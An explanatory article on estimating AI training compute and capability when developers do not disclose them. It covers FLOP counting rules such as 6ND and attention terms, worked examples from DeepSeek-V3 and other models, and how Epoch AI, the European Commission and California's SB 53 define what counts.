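# Estimating the training compute and capability of AI systems when they cannot be measured directly

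## What is being estimated, and why is it often hidden?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Capability is what the model can do, such as answering questions, writing software or planning an experiment. Researchers use both to compare models and track how fast the field is advancing, and some governments use training compute to decide which models a law covers. The developers of the most advanced models now rarely publish their training compute, and outsiders can often test capability only in part. Analysts therefore infer both from available evidence, including a model's design, the chips and money used to develop it, and its test scores.

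### How developers build a model

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in a design called the architecture. Text enters the model as short chunks called tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. For leading models, the software has repeated this over tens of trillions of tokens for more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

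Post-training turns the result into something people can use. It includes further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers have relied increasingly on this stage. Some of the resulting models, known as reasoning models, write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes extra computation each time they are used.

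### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Totals are so large that people write them in scientific notation, where a small change in the exponent is a large change in compute. A training run of 10^25 FLOP uses a 1 followed by 25 zeros of these operations, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs ten times the chips, or ten times the time.

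Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a calculation for one chip that makes the scale easier to grasp. An Nvidia A100, working at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Ten thousand of these chips would therefore reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over five weeks and 10^26 in about a year. Real runs take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a large public database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs. (FLOP counts operations in total. The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, operations per second, and mixing up the two is a common mistake.)

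Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, it increases from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in roughly twenty months. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to an estimate from the *International AI Safety Report* cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

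Capability has no such natural unit. It is usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Each score covers only one kind of task, and current models are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that they can excel on difficult benchmarks and still fail at basic tasks. It also warns that benchmark results often overstate how useful a system is in practice. Even testers with full access to a model therefore have to estimate its capability from incomplete evidence.

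### Why compute and capability go together, and why they drift apart

With more compute, developers can train models with more parameters on more text. For a given architecture and training method, the model's prediction error falls along a fairly regular curve as compute increases, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Models with lower error tend to be more capable. Within one family of models, the relationship is close enough to predict capability from compute, and Epoch AI cites the coding performance of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, as a successful example. Across families that differ in design, data or training, compute and benchmark scores still correlate, but much more loosely.

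The main reason is that algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a training method obtains from a given amount of compute, improves every year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure by how much. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one public collection of text, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over those six years, better data had the same effect as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and better recipes had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains simply multiply, a developer in 2025 could do with one unit of compute what took about 44 units in 2019. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of 10^25, and their test scores were noisy, so the multiplier for the biggest models could be quite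 different, though it would be surprising if it were close to one.

Post-training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI, in an essay written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that was probably built from it. The score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48 to 77 per cent, and the score on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 50 to 95 per cent. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would have changed the scores very little. Some of the gain came from letting o1-high think for longer on each question, which uses compute that is not counted as training compute. Similarly, a model with a web browser or a coding environment can do things that it cannot do without them.

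The change also appears in aggregate scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score inferred from many benchmarks, and finds growth 90 per cent faster from April 2024 onwards. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time and may have contributed, but the timing alone cannot separate their effect from that of bigger training runs. *My picture of the present in AI* offers an informed guess that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall AI progress.

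A compute figure is therefore most useful for comparing models from the same period that were trained in similar ways. Models trained several years apart with the same compute can differ greatly in capability.

### Why the figures are missing

Training compute is often hidden mostly because companies keep it secret for commercial reasons. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. Only IBM and Writer, a firm that sells AI to businesses, revealed the compute of their final training run. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on all nine questions about compute. AI21 Labs reported 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure for its 2025 flagship. Frontier models are especially hard to study because the developers of the models thought to use the most compute reveal the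 least.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies treat compute as a competitive advantage. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the same explanation in December 2026, when the company disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, McCandlish added that Anthropic cannot see its rivals' figures either. Labs also rarely share data on how well their models perform after pretraining alone, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

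Developers that keep their training compute secret often also withhold the facts an outsider could use to calculate it. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models. Some developers release a model's parameters for download, so anyone can count them, but the download doesn't include how much text the developer used or how long training took. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) names DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as influential companies that release parameters but remain quite opaque about much else.

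Capability data may also be missing because a developer keeps a model for internal use or shows it only to selected partners, so outsiders can't run benchmarks on it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access when it checked one of Anthropic's risk reports. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's own test suites. Readers without METR's access can't check that evidence themselves.

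Released models are also hard to measure. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, developers offered 45 only through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers. Testers can send prompts to these models but cannot inspect their internals, and they pay for every token, so their budget can affect the result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated computer network, "The Last Ones", that a human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to break into. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that no model succeeded until testers allowed at least 30 million tokens for the attempt. A tester with a smaller budget would have recorded a failure and might have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

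Capability also becomes harder to measure over time. Developers withdraw old models from service, after which outsiders cannot run them on newer tests. Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and the benchmark can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. o1-high scored 95 per cent on MATH Level 5, so its successors could gain at most five points, however much better they were at mathematics. *My picture of the present in AI* describes METR's older measure of the length of task that AI can complete as mostly saturated too.

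### Who needs the figures

Regulators need estimates of training compute because some laws attach duties to models above a set amount of it. Heim and Koessler defend these thresholds because a developer can calculate compute cheaply, and before the model is released or even trained, whereas a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. They recommend using compute only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve closer examination.

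Forecasters extrapolate from past trends, and missing data distorts those trends. In Stanford HAI's chart, parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but its editors warn that this probably understates the real growth because the companies with the largest models no longer report their counts. The editors also find that American models use more compute than Chinese ones, but say they cannot fully substantiate the comparison for recent years because American developers have not published their figures.

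Researchers who study the causes of AI progress try to separate the gains from more compute from the gains from better methods. They usually estimate the contribution of methods by subtracting the contribution of compute from the total gain. If they overestimate a model's compute, they credit compute with some of the improvement that came from better methods. Governments considering limits on computing power would then overestimate how much AI progress depends on it.

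### Proxies and fallbacks

A proxy is a quantity that someone measures in place of one they cannot measure. Suppose a town wants to know how many people came to a street festival that had no gates or tickets. It can weigh the rubbish left behind and use the weight as a proxy for attendance.

The town might go further and commit in writing, in advance, to weighing everything at eight the next morning, dividing by 400 grams a person, and doing the same every year. This is a fixed-methodology proxy. The estimate may be wrong, but it will tend to be wrong in the same direction each year, which makes comparisons fairer. Fixing the method also prevents officials from choosing one after seeing which gives the more flattering number. The town might specify in the same document that it will use the number of train tickets sold that day if the scales break. The ticket count is then a fallback estimator,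 the method used when the inputs of the preferred one are missing.

An estimation method can become less accurate even if it stays the same. If festival visitors start to bring reusable cups, each person leaves less rubbish, so a crowd estimate based on rubbish can fall while the crowd grows. Training compute has the same problem as a proxy for capability, because each year more efficient algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute.

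Epoch AI uses a comparable sequence of methods for its database. Its staff enter the developer's own figure if there is one. If not, they prefer to count the operations from the model's architecture and data. If they can't, they calculate compute from the chips and the length of the training run. When details of both kinds are scarce, they may compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know. This last method infers compute from capability, the reverse of what regulators do. Epoch AI therefore advises leaving such estimates out of any study of how compute and benchmark scores relate, since the results would partly reflect the relationship assumed in making the estimates.

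### Estimates and forecasts

A developer can measure the compute of its own training run by logging the operations, while an outsider has to estimate it from chips, dates and prices. The run is over and the total has a definite value, so more evidence can narrow the estimate, and a later disclosure can show how far off it was. A forecast concerns something that has not happened yet, such as the compute of the largest training run in 2028. Even perfect knowledge of the present would leave a forecast uncertain, because companies may change their plans, run short of chips or find a method that needs less compute.

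Estimating and forecasting sometimes overlap. A developer that calculates the compute of a planned run is, strictly, forecasting, even though it knows the design and has reserved the chips. Forecasts also often need estimates to settle them. If forecasters bet on whether any model will exceed 10^27 FLOP of training compute by a certain date, and no company has published a figure by then, settling the bet requires someone to estimate how much compute existing models used.

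## What counts as training compute?

Two analysts with the same complete records can correctly report different training compute for the same model because they count different things. For example, Microsoft trained phi-4 largely on text written by other models. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4, so an analyst who counts it will report a noticeably higher total than one who doesn't.

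### The rules in use

Epoch AI's database gives each model's total training compute, including that of any pretrained model the developer built on. The total is the sum of pretraining and post-training compute, and a separate column also records fine-tuning compute. Epoch AI excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by a model).

In the European Union, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. Under an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose,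 they count only the compute that directly contributed to updating its parameters, so the same model can have two correct figures. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law has no provision on synthetic data, teacher models or experiments, so developers have to decide whether these count as training. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition by January 2027 and every year after that.

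Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in a report for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, suggest counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that developers should count nearly all the compute they use to develop the final system, because any narrower rule would give them a reason to move work into exempt categories.

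### The model's own training

All of these rules include the final pretraining run, but analysts still have to agree on the unit. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition in one step. Epoch AI counts this as two FLOP, so analysts who count it as one will report half as much. Chips can also run faster by using less precise numbers. Neither Epoch AI nor the Commission adjusts for this, so both count an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers.

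To save memory, training software can discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The European Commission lets providers leave this repeated work out of the total. If the software recalculated all of its intermediate results, it would perform about a third more operations than the official count includes. A developer that measures compute by logging its chips' activity would have to subtract the repeated operations to match that count.

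Fine-tuning on chosen examples also counts everywhere, but it usually takes little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that this fine-tuning took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 405B, a large Meta model, or roughly 1 per cent of its pretraining compute.

Reinforcement learning is harder to account for because it uses compute both to produce attempts and to update the parameters. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind trained to play the board game Go entirely through games against itself, is an extreme case. Before each move it searched through many possible continuations, and the move it chose became a training example. According to Erben and colleagues, the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and the training on that move about 10^11, so counting only the training step would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute.

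Erben and colleagues would count the search. The moves were useful because they reflected the program's ability at that point in training, and they would have been much less useful for training a different program. The same reasoning applies to a language model that learns from its own attempts at mathematics problems. The Commission's general rule leads to the same result, and SB 53 names reinforcement learning without separating the two kinds of work.

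Anthropic's figure for most of its 2026 Claude models, under 10^26 FLOP, raised the same question. backslashN (2026) notes in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* that the company later clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. To compare the figure with a count under the EU rules, a reader would also need to know how Anthropic treated synthetic data.

### Synthetic data, teachers and reward models

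The rules differ most on whether to count compute used by other models. For synthetic data that is not public, the European Commission wants providers to count the compute used to generate it, including any data they discarded. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 would count the compute for all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because providers may be unable to distinguish it from other public web data.

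Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They compare such data to text written by people, which developers can store and use to train any number of models. An auditor may not be able to tell which parts of a dataset came from a model, or which model that was. Their rule also treats a company that generates its own data the same as one that buys it. But they concede that the AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, and the Commission followed that text.

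Distillation raises a bigger problem because the amounts of compute involved can be much larger. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the detailed outputs of a larger "teacher". According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97 per cent of the capability of its teacher, BERT, using 3 per cent of the compute. An analyst who included BERT's compute would report a total more than 30 times larger than one who counted only DistilBERT's.

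The Commission's final guidelines let providers omit the compute used to train a teacher model. Casper and colleagues call this omission the "distillation loophole" and note that an earlier draft had included that compute. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted training budget of 6 million dollars. That budget excludes the training of R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled to help produce V3. The excluded compute is probably modest, because DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's own pretrained base, and Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a sister model, took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining that base. A developer that trained a huge teacher from scratch and sold only its student would be a much better example.

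There is also a case for excluding the teacher's compute. Meta distilved both the small and the mid-sized Llama 4 models from one larger model, Behemoth. Adding Behemoth's full training compute to each would count the same operations twice, and nobody has a good way to divide them between the two. Erben and colleagues would count the compute a finished teacher uses to produce outputs for its student, but not the compute used to train the teacher, unless the two models learn from each other during training.

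Reward models score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The Commission exempts the compute used to train them, although they can matter a great deal. When an OpenAI system reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the company's researchers partly credited reward models and a "universal verifier".

One post-training stage can contain several of these categories. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B. The research institute AllenAI used direct preference optimisation to teach this model which of two answers people would prefer. AllenAI collected prompts and had Tülu and a pool of outside models answer them. Another model graded the answers, and AllenAI paired good ones with poor ones. AllenAI then calculated how likely an earlier copy of Tülu was to give each answer, and used those probabilities when updating the model.

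The test that Erben and colleagues propose excludes the compute for the prompts, answers and grades, because another developer could reuse them. It includes the compute for the updates, and also for the probabilities because they are useless for any other model. The updates and probabilities together took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or one part in 80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used in the model's original training. The Commission's rule would also count the compute used to write the answers, unless the answers were public.

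None of this makes any difference to a total of that size. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers should not have to track small items in detail if together they make up less than 20 per cent of the total. But the stage raised Tülu's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2, so they would let regulators ask for the details of a technique that uses little compute but seems to matter.

### Failed runs, experiments and merged models

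Before a final run, developers train many smaller models to test ideas, and some large runs fail. The European Commission exempts this compute if it improved the final model only through what people learned from it. Erben and colleagues agree, because the lessons from one experiment may help a series of models. Casper and colleagues object that developers could use such exemptions to leave much of their work uncounted. They admit that it is unclear whether general research should count, and propose that developers submit itemised accounts explaining what they left out.

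Researchers also disagree about whether to count compute used for safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers are not penalised for doing them. Erben and colleagues advise against judging a technique by its purpose, because safety training often makes a model more capable as well. The Commission exempts tests that only diagnose problems, but it counts refusal training because that changes the model's parameters.

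When a developer combines finished models, the total can differ by a factor of ten depending on how the compute is counted. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the combined parameters, so the total is 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest amount used for any one model, 10^25 FLOP, because combining models rarely adds their abilities together. They recognise that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute, but they know of no evidence that anyone has.

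### One model, four totals

An invented example shows the effect of these rules. A developer pretrains a model with 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, then adds some fine-tuning and a fair amount of reinforcement learning. A larger teacher model generates part of the pretraining text, and the developer keeps this text private. The compute used to generate it, relative to pretraining, is close to phi-4's. All figures in the table are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10 and the Californian one is 100.

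| Item | Epoch AI | European Commission | State of California | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Writing the private synthetic text, including rejected samples | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Training the teacher | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.0 |
| Training the reward model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
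| Failed runs and experiments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35.0 |
| Total | 9.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 106.2 |

In the Californian column, we assume that a developer counts only the compute that SB 53 names. On that reading, the model is far below the state's threshold, but it would be just above the threshold if the law used the broadest rule. In the EU, the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rule. Someone who looked the model up in Epoch AI's database would find 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and might wrongly conclude that the EU's extra duties did not apply.

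If the developer published the synthetic text on the web before training on it, the Commission's total would also fall to 9.0, although the model would be the same. The difference of 2.0 is smaller than the 30 per cent error that the Commission tolerates in a provider's estimate, so the result in a close case like this one can depend as much on the quality of the measurement as on the rule. Counting the teacher and the experiments, however, raises the total from 9 to 106, which is a larger difference than any plausible measurement error could produce.

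### Should every operation count the same?

All these totals weight every operation equally, but some operations improve a model more than others. For example, o1-high scored much higher than GPT-4o after comparatively little extra training. Epoch AI and its co-authors from Google DeepMind give a clearer example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which scored 10 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, when its reinforcement learning began and 71 per cent after 8,000 training steps.

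Both comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of reasoning training, because o1-high also spent more compute on each answer and because such training helps most in mathematics and science. It also works only on a model that has already had extensive pretraining. Even so, the difference is too large to dismiss. If developers keep shifting compute towards reasoning training, a model could stay below a threshold and still be more capable than the models lawmakers had in mind when they set it.

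Epoch AI and its co-authors wrote that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year. That pace could not last long, because reasoning training that started at a tenth of pretraining compute would catch up within about half a year, and after that it could grow only as fast as a developer's total supply of chips.

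A regulator could give operations in reinforcement learning extra weight, but nobody knows whether the right weight is 1.5 or 15. In the invented model, any weight above about 1.7 would push Epoch AI's total past 10^25 FLOP. The right weight probably also changes with the task, the strength of the base model and the quality of the reward model. Epoch AI and its co-authors concede that researchers understand poorly what each use of compute contributes, and even less how the uses interact. Any weight a regulator chose now would be a guess that developers would have good reason to dispute.

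A simple sum has faults, but developers can calculate it before training starts, and auditors can check it afterwards and compare it between companies. Epoch AI and its co-authors also expect the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most. The sum is therefore good enough for a first filter, but not for ranking two models with close totals, particularly if one had much more reinforcement learning.

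### One model's compute and a company's compute

Under any of the narrower rules, adding up a company's known models greatly understates the compute it uses for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026) compared the two for three developers in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimates for 2024. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, they took research spending from the listing documents and estimated the cost of each released model's final training, including post-training.

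| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. The shares for final runs are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on the cost of training one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been between $5 million and $51 million. Z.ai's documents cover only the computing services it bought from others, so its true share may be lower. But even if each share were twice as large, final runs would still account for less than half of the spending.

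These figures are final runs' shares of spending, and their shares of operations are probably higher. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix bugs or wait for the next job, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. If final runs took 10 per cent of the money and experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, final runs would account for about 18 per cent of the operations, and a list of finished models would miss roughly four fifths of the total.

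Anthropic's spending also suggests that "training" in a company's accounts includes a great deal of experimentation. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training its models. At $2 an hour for an advanced Nvidia chip and 30 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million, so $4.1 billion would pay for about 22 of them. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than one such run. The spending and the models do not belong to exactly the same period, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

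Researchers studying how far AI progress depends on computing power need a company's total compute, because developers find better methods by running experiments. If a finished model took little compute to train, a developer with few chips may be able to copy it once the method is known, but could not necessarily have invented it. Epoch AI estimates company totals from chips instead of models, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how it does this for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. The estimates count the computing power each developer uses, whether owned or rented, including compute for answering customers' requests as well as for research.

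## How is compute calculated when the main facts are published?

If a developer publishes a model's size, the amount of text it trained on, the chips used and the length of the run, an outsider can calculate the training compute in two ways. The first uses the model's size and the amount of text to calculate how many operations the training required. The second calculates how many operations the chips could have performed in that time at full speed, then multiplies by the utilisation, which is the fraction of full speed they achieved. DeepSeek published all four facts about DeepSeek-V3, so anyone can try both methods on it.

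### Where 6ND comes from

The usual rule for counting operations is C = 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues gave an early version of this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

Most of a language model's parameters are weights that connect a layer's inputs to its outputs. A layer with three inputs and two outputs, for example, has six weights. To process a token, the software multiplies each weight by its input and adds the result to a running total for the output, so this layer takes six multiplications and about six additions. By the same count, a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token. This step, called the forward pass, ends with a prediction of the next token.

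After measuring the error, the software works backwards through the layers. In this backward pass, it does two calculations for each layer. The first finds how the error would change if each weight changed, which the software uses to adjust the weights. The second finds how the error would change if each input to the layer changed. Those inputs are the outputs of the layer before, so the software needs this result to continue backwards. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations per token. The two passes together take about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the whole run.

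Adjusting the weights takes a few more operations per parameter, but this happens once per batch of text, not once per token. DeepSeek-V3's batches grew to about 63 million tokens, so the adjustment added almost nothing to the total compute.

D counts every token the model processes, including repeats, so training on the same trillion tokens twice makes D two trillion. The factor of six can also change. Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, keeping its parameters fixed while training the rest. The software then skips the first backward calculation for the frozen part, so each frozen parameter requires four operations per token, as Erben and colleagues note.

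### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is usually attention. In every layer, attention compares each token with the earlier tokens in the passage, then uses the results to take a weighted average of information from them. Both steps multiply numbers from one token by numbers from another without using any parameters, so the parameter count N doesn't cover this work.

*CWM* (2025), a technical report on a Meta model for writing code, derives the missing term. The derivation is for a passage of S tokens and a model of width d, which means that the model represents each token as d numbers between layers. In one layer's forward pass, comparing every token with every other takes 2S²d operations, and the averaging takes another 2S²d. The backward pass takes twice as many, which brings the total to 12S²d. But a token only needs information from earlier tokens, so the software can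 skip half of this work, leaving 6S²d. This is 6Sd per token for each layer, so a model with L layers needs 6LSd operations per token on top of 6N.

Attention adds proportionally more compute when passages are longer and less when the model is wider. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues describe, N is about 12Ld², where L is the number of layers and d is the model's width, so attention adds a fraction S/(12d) to the total for passages of S tokens. They could ignore it because most of their passages had only 1,024 tokens. For a model 8,192 wide, attention would add about 8 per cent with passages of 8,192 tokens and 133 per cent with passages of 131,072.

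Developers usually train on long passages only briefly. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, and used passages of 131,000 tokens for about 5 per cent of the training. For this model, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from 6ND and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, so the 6ND figure is about 6 per cent too low. They would switch to a more detailed formula if developers began to train mainly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens.

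Whether to count the vocabulary is a smaller problem. A model begins by looking up each token in a table of numbers, which takes no arithmetic. It ends by multiplying its result by a table of the same size to score every possible next token, and this multiplication adds compute. Kaplan and colleagues exclude the lookup table from N and the final multiplication from their compute, while other published parameter counts may include one table or both. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) has a separate term for the final multiplication and warns that ignoring the vocabulary biases estimates for small models. In DeepSeek-V3, each table has about 0.9 billion parameters, or 2.5 per cent of those active for a token, so an analyst can safely ignore the vocabulary.

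The final multiplication matters more in the original Transformer, where it makes up about 15 per cent of the forward pass. The paper "Attention Is All You Need" introduced this Google model in 2017, and most language models still follow its design. Epoch AI uses the model to show how to count operations layer by layer, but mistakenly sets the width of the input to attention at 64. That is the output size of a single attention head, one of 16 units that work side by side. Each head reads the full width of 1,024.

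With the correct width, an attention layer takes 8.5 million operations per token instead of 2.6 million, and the forward pass takes 4.2 × 10^8 instead of 3.1 × 10^8. Multiplying by three to include the backward pass, and by the 7.5 billion tokens in the run, gives 9.3 × 10^18 FLOP, compared with Epoch AI's total of 7.0 × 10^18. A check against the 6ND shortcut would have revealed the error, because 6ND with the model's published 213 million parameters gives 9.6 × 10^18.

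6ND fails completely for models that use the same parameters many times on one input. Image models often contain convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across a picture. Sixteen filters of 5 × 5 × 5 weights have only 2,000 parameters between them. If the software applies them at 40,000 positions in a picture, the forward pass takes 160 million operations, or 80,000 per parameter instead of two. Epoch AI therefore recommends counting connections, not parameters, for such models. (Its own worked example of this layer arrives at 10^12 operations, because it squares the dimensions of the picture where it should square those of the filter.)

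### Mixture-of-experts models

For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters, those the model uses for a given token. In each expert layer, a router chooses a few of many small networks, called experts, for each token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active.

Readers can check the active parameter count from the model's design. Each expert has three 7,168 × 2,048 weight matrices, totaling 44 million parameters. The model has 58 expert layers with 257 experts each, for a total of 656 billion parameters. Each token passes through only nine experts per layer, which use 23 billion parameters across all 58 layers. Every token also uses about 14 billion parameters outside these experts, mostly in the attention layers, bringing the active total to about 37 billion.

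DeepSeek pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

An analyst who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high. The mistake would put the model far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, when it is well below it.

A later DeepSeek paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives a more detailed count of about 250 billion training operations per token with passages of 4,096 tokens, while the 6N shortcut gives 222 billion. The detailed count brings the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 13 per cent more than the shortcut.

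Attention explains the difference, but the standard term for it, 6LSd, has to be corrected for DeepSeek-V3's unusual design. With 61 layers and a width of 7,168, that term gives only 11 billion operations per token. The model has 128 attention heads, and each uses 192 numbers to compare tokens and 128 to take averages, so attention handles many more numbers per token than the model's width suggests. With these dimensions, attention takes about 31 billion operations per token, which brings the total to 253 billion, close to DeepSeek's figure. Neither count appears to include a small extra module used in training to predict one token further ahead, which would add about 4 per cent.

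The 6ND shortcut was much less accurate for the next stage of DeepSeek-V3's training. After pretraining, DeepSeek taught the model to handle long documents by training it on 63 billion tokens in passages of 32,000 tokens, and another 63 billion in passages of 128,000. 6ND gives 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP for this stage, while a count that includes attention gives about 1.05 × 10^23, nearly four times as much. The chip records also suggest that 6ND is too low, since the stage used 0.85 per cent as many tokens as pretraining but 4.5 per cent as many chip-hours. The stage still added only about 3 per cent to the model's total compute.

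### Counting from the hardware

The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Developers often report the number of chips and the training time as a single figure. For example, 128 chips running for two days make 256 chip-days. Each chip's peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet.

Epoch AI demonstrates the method with ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020 that generates pictures. OpenAI wrote that its largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second (125 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 30 per cent:

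2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI supplied only the chip-days, so Epoch AI had to assume the number format and the utilisation. It chose 16-bit because a large company training a large model in 2020 had good reason to use the fastest option. It would normally assume 30 to 40 per cent utilisation, but it used 30 because the V100 reaches its top speed only on calculations with suitable dimensions. At 40 per cent, the estimate would have been 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

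### Utilisation

Chips spend some of their time idle, waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. Training a large model involves more of these delays because developers have to spread the model over many chips.

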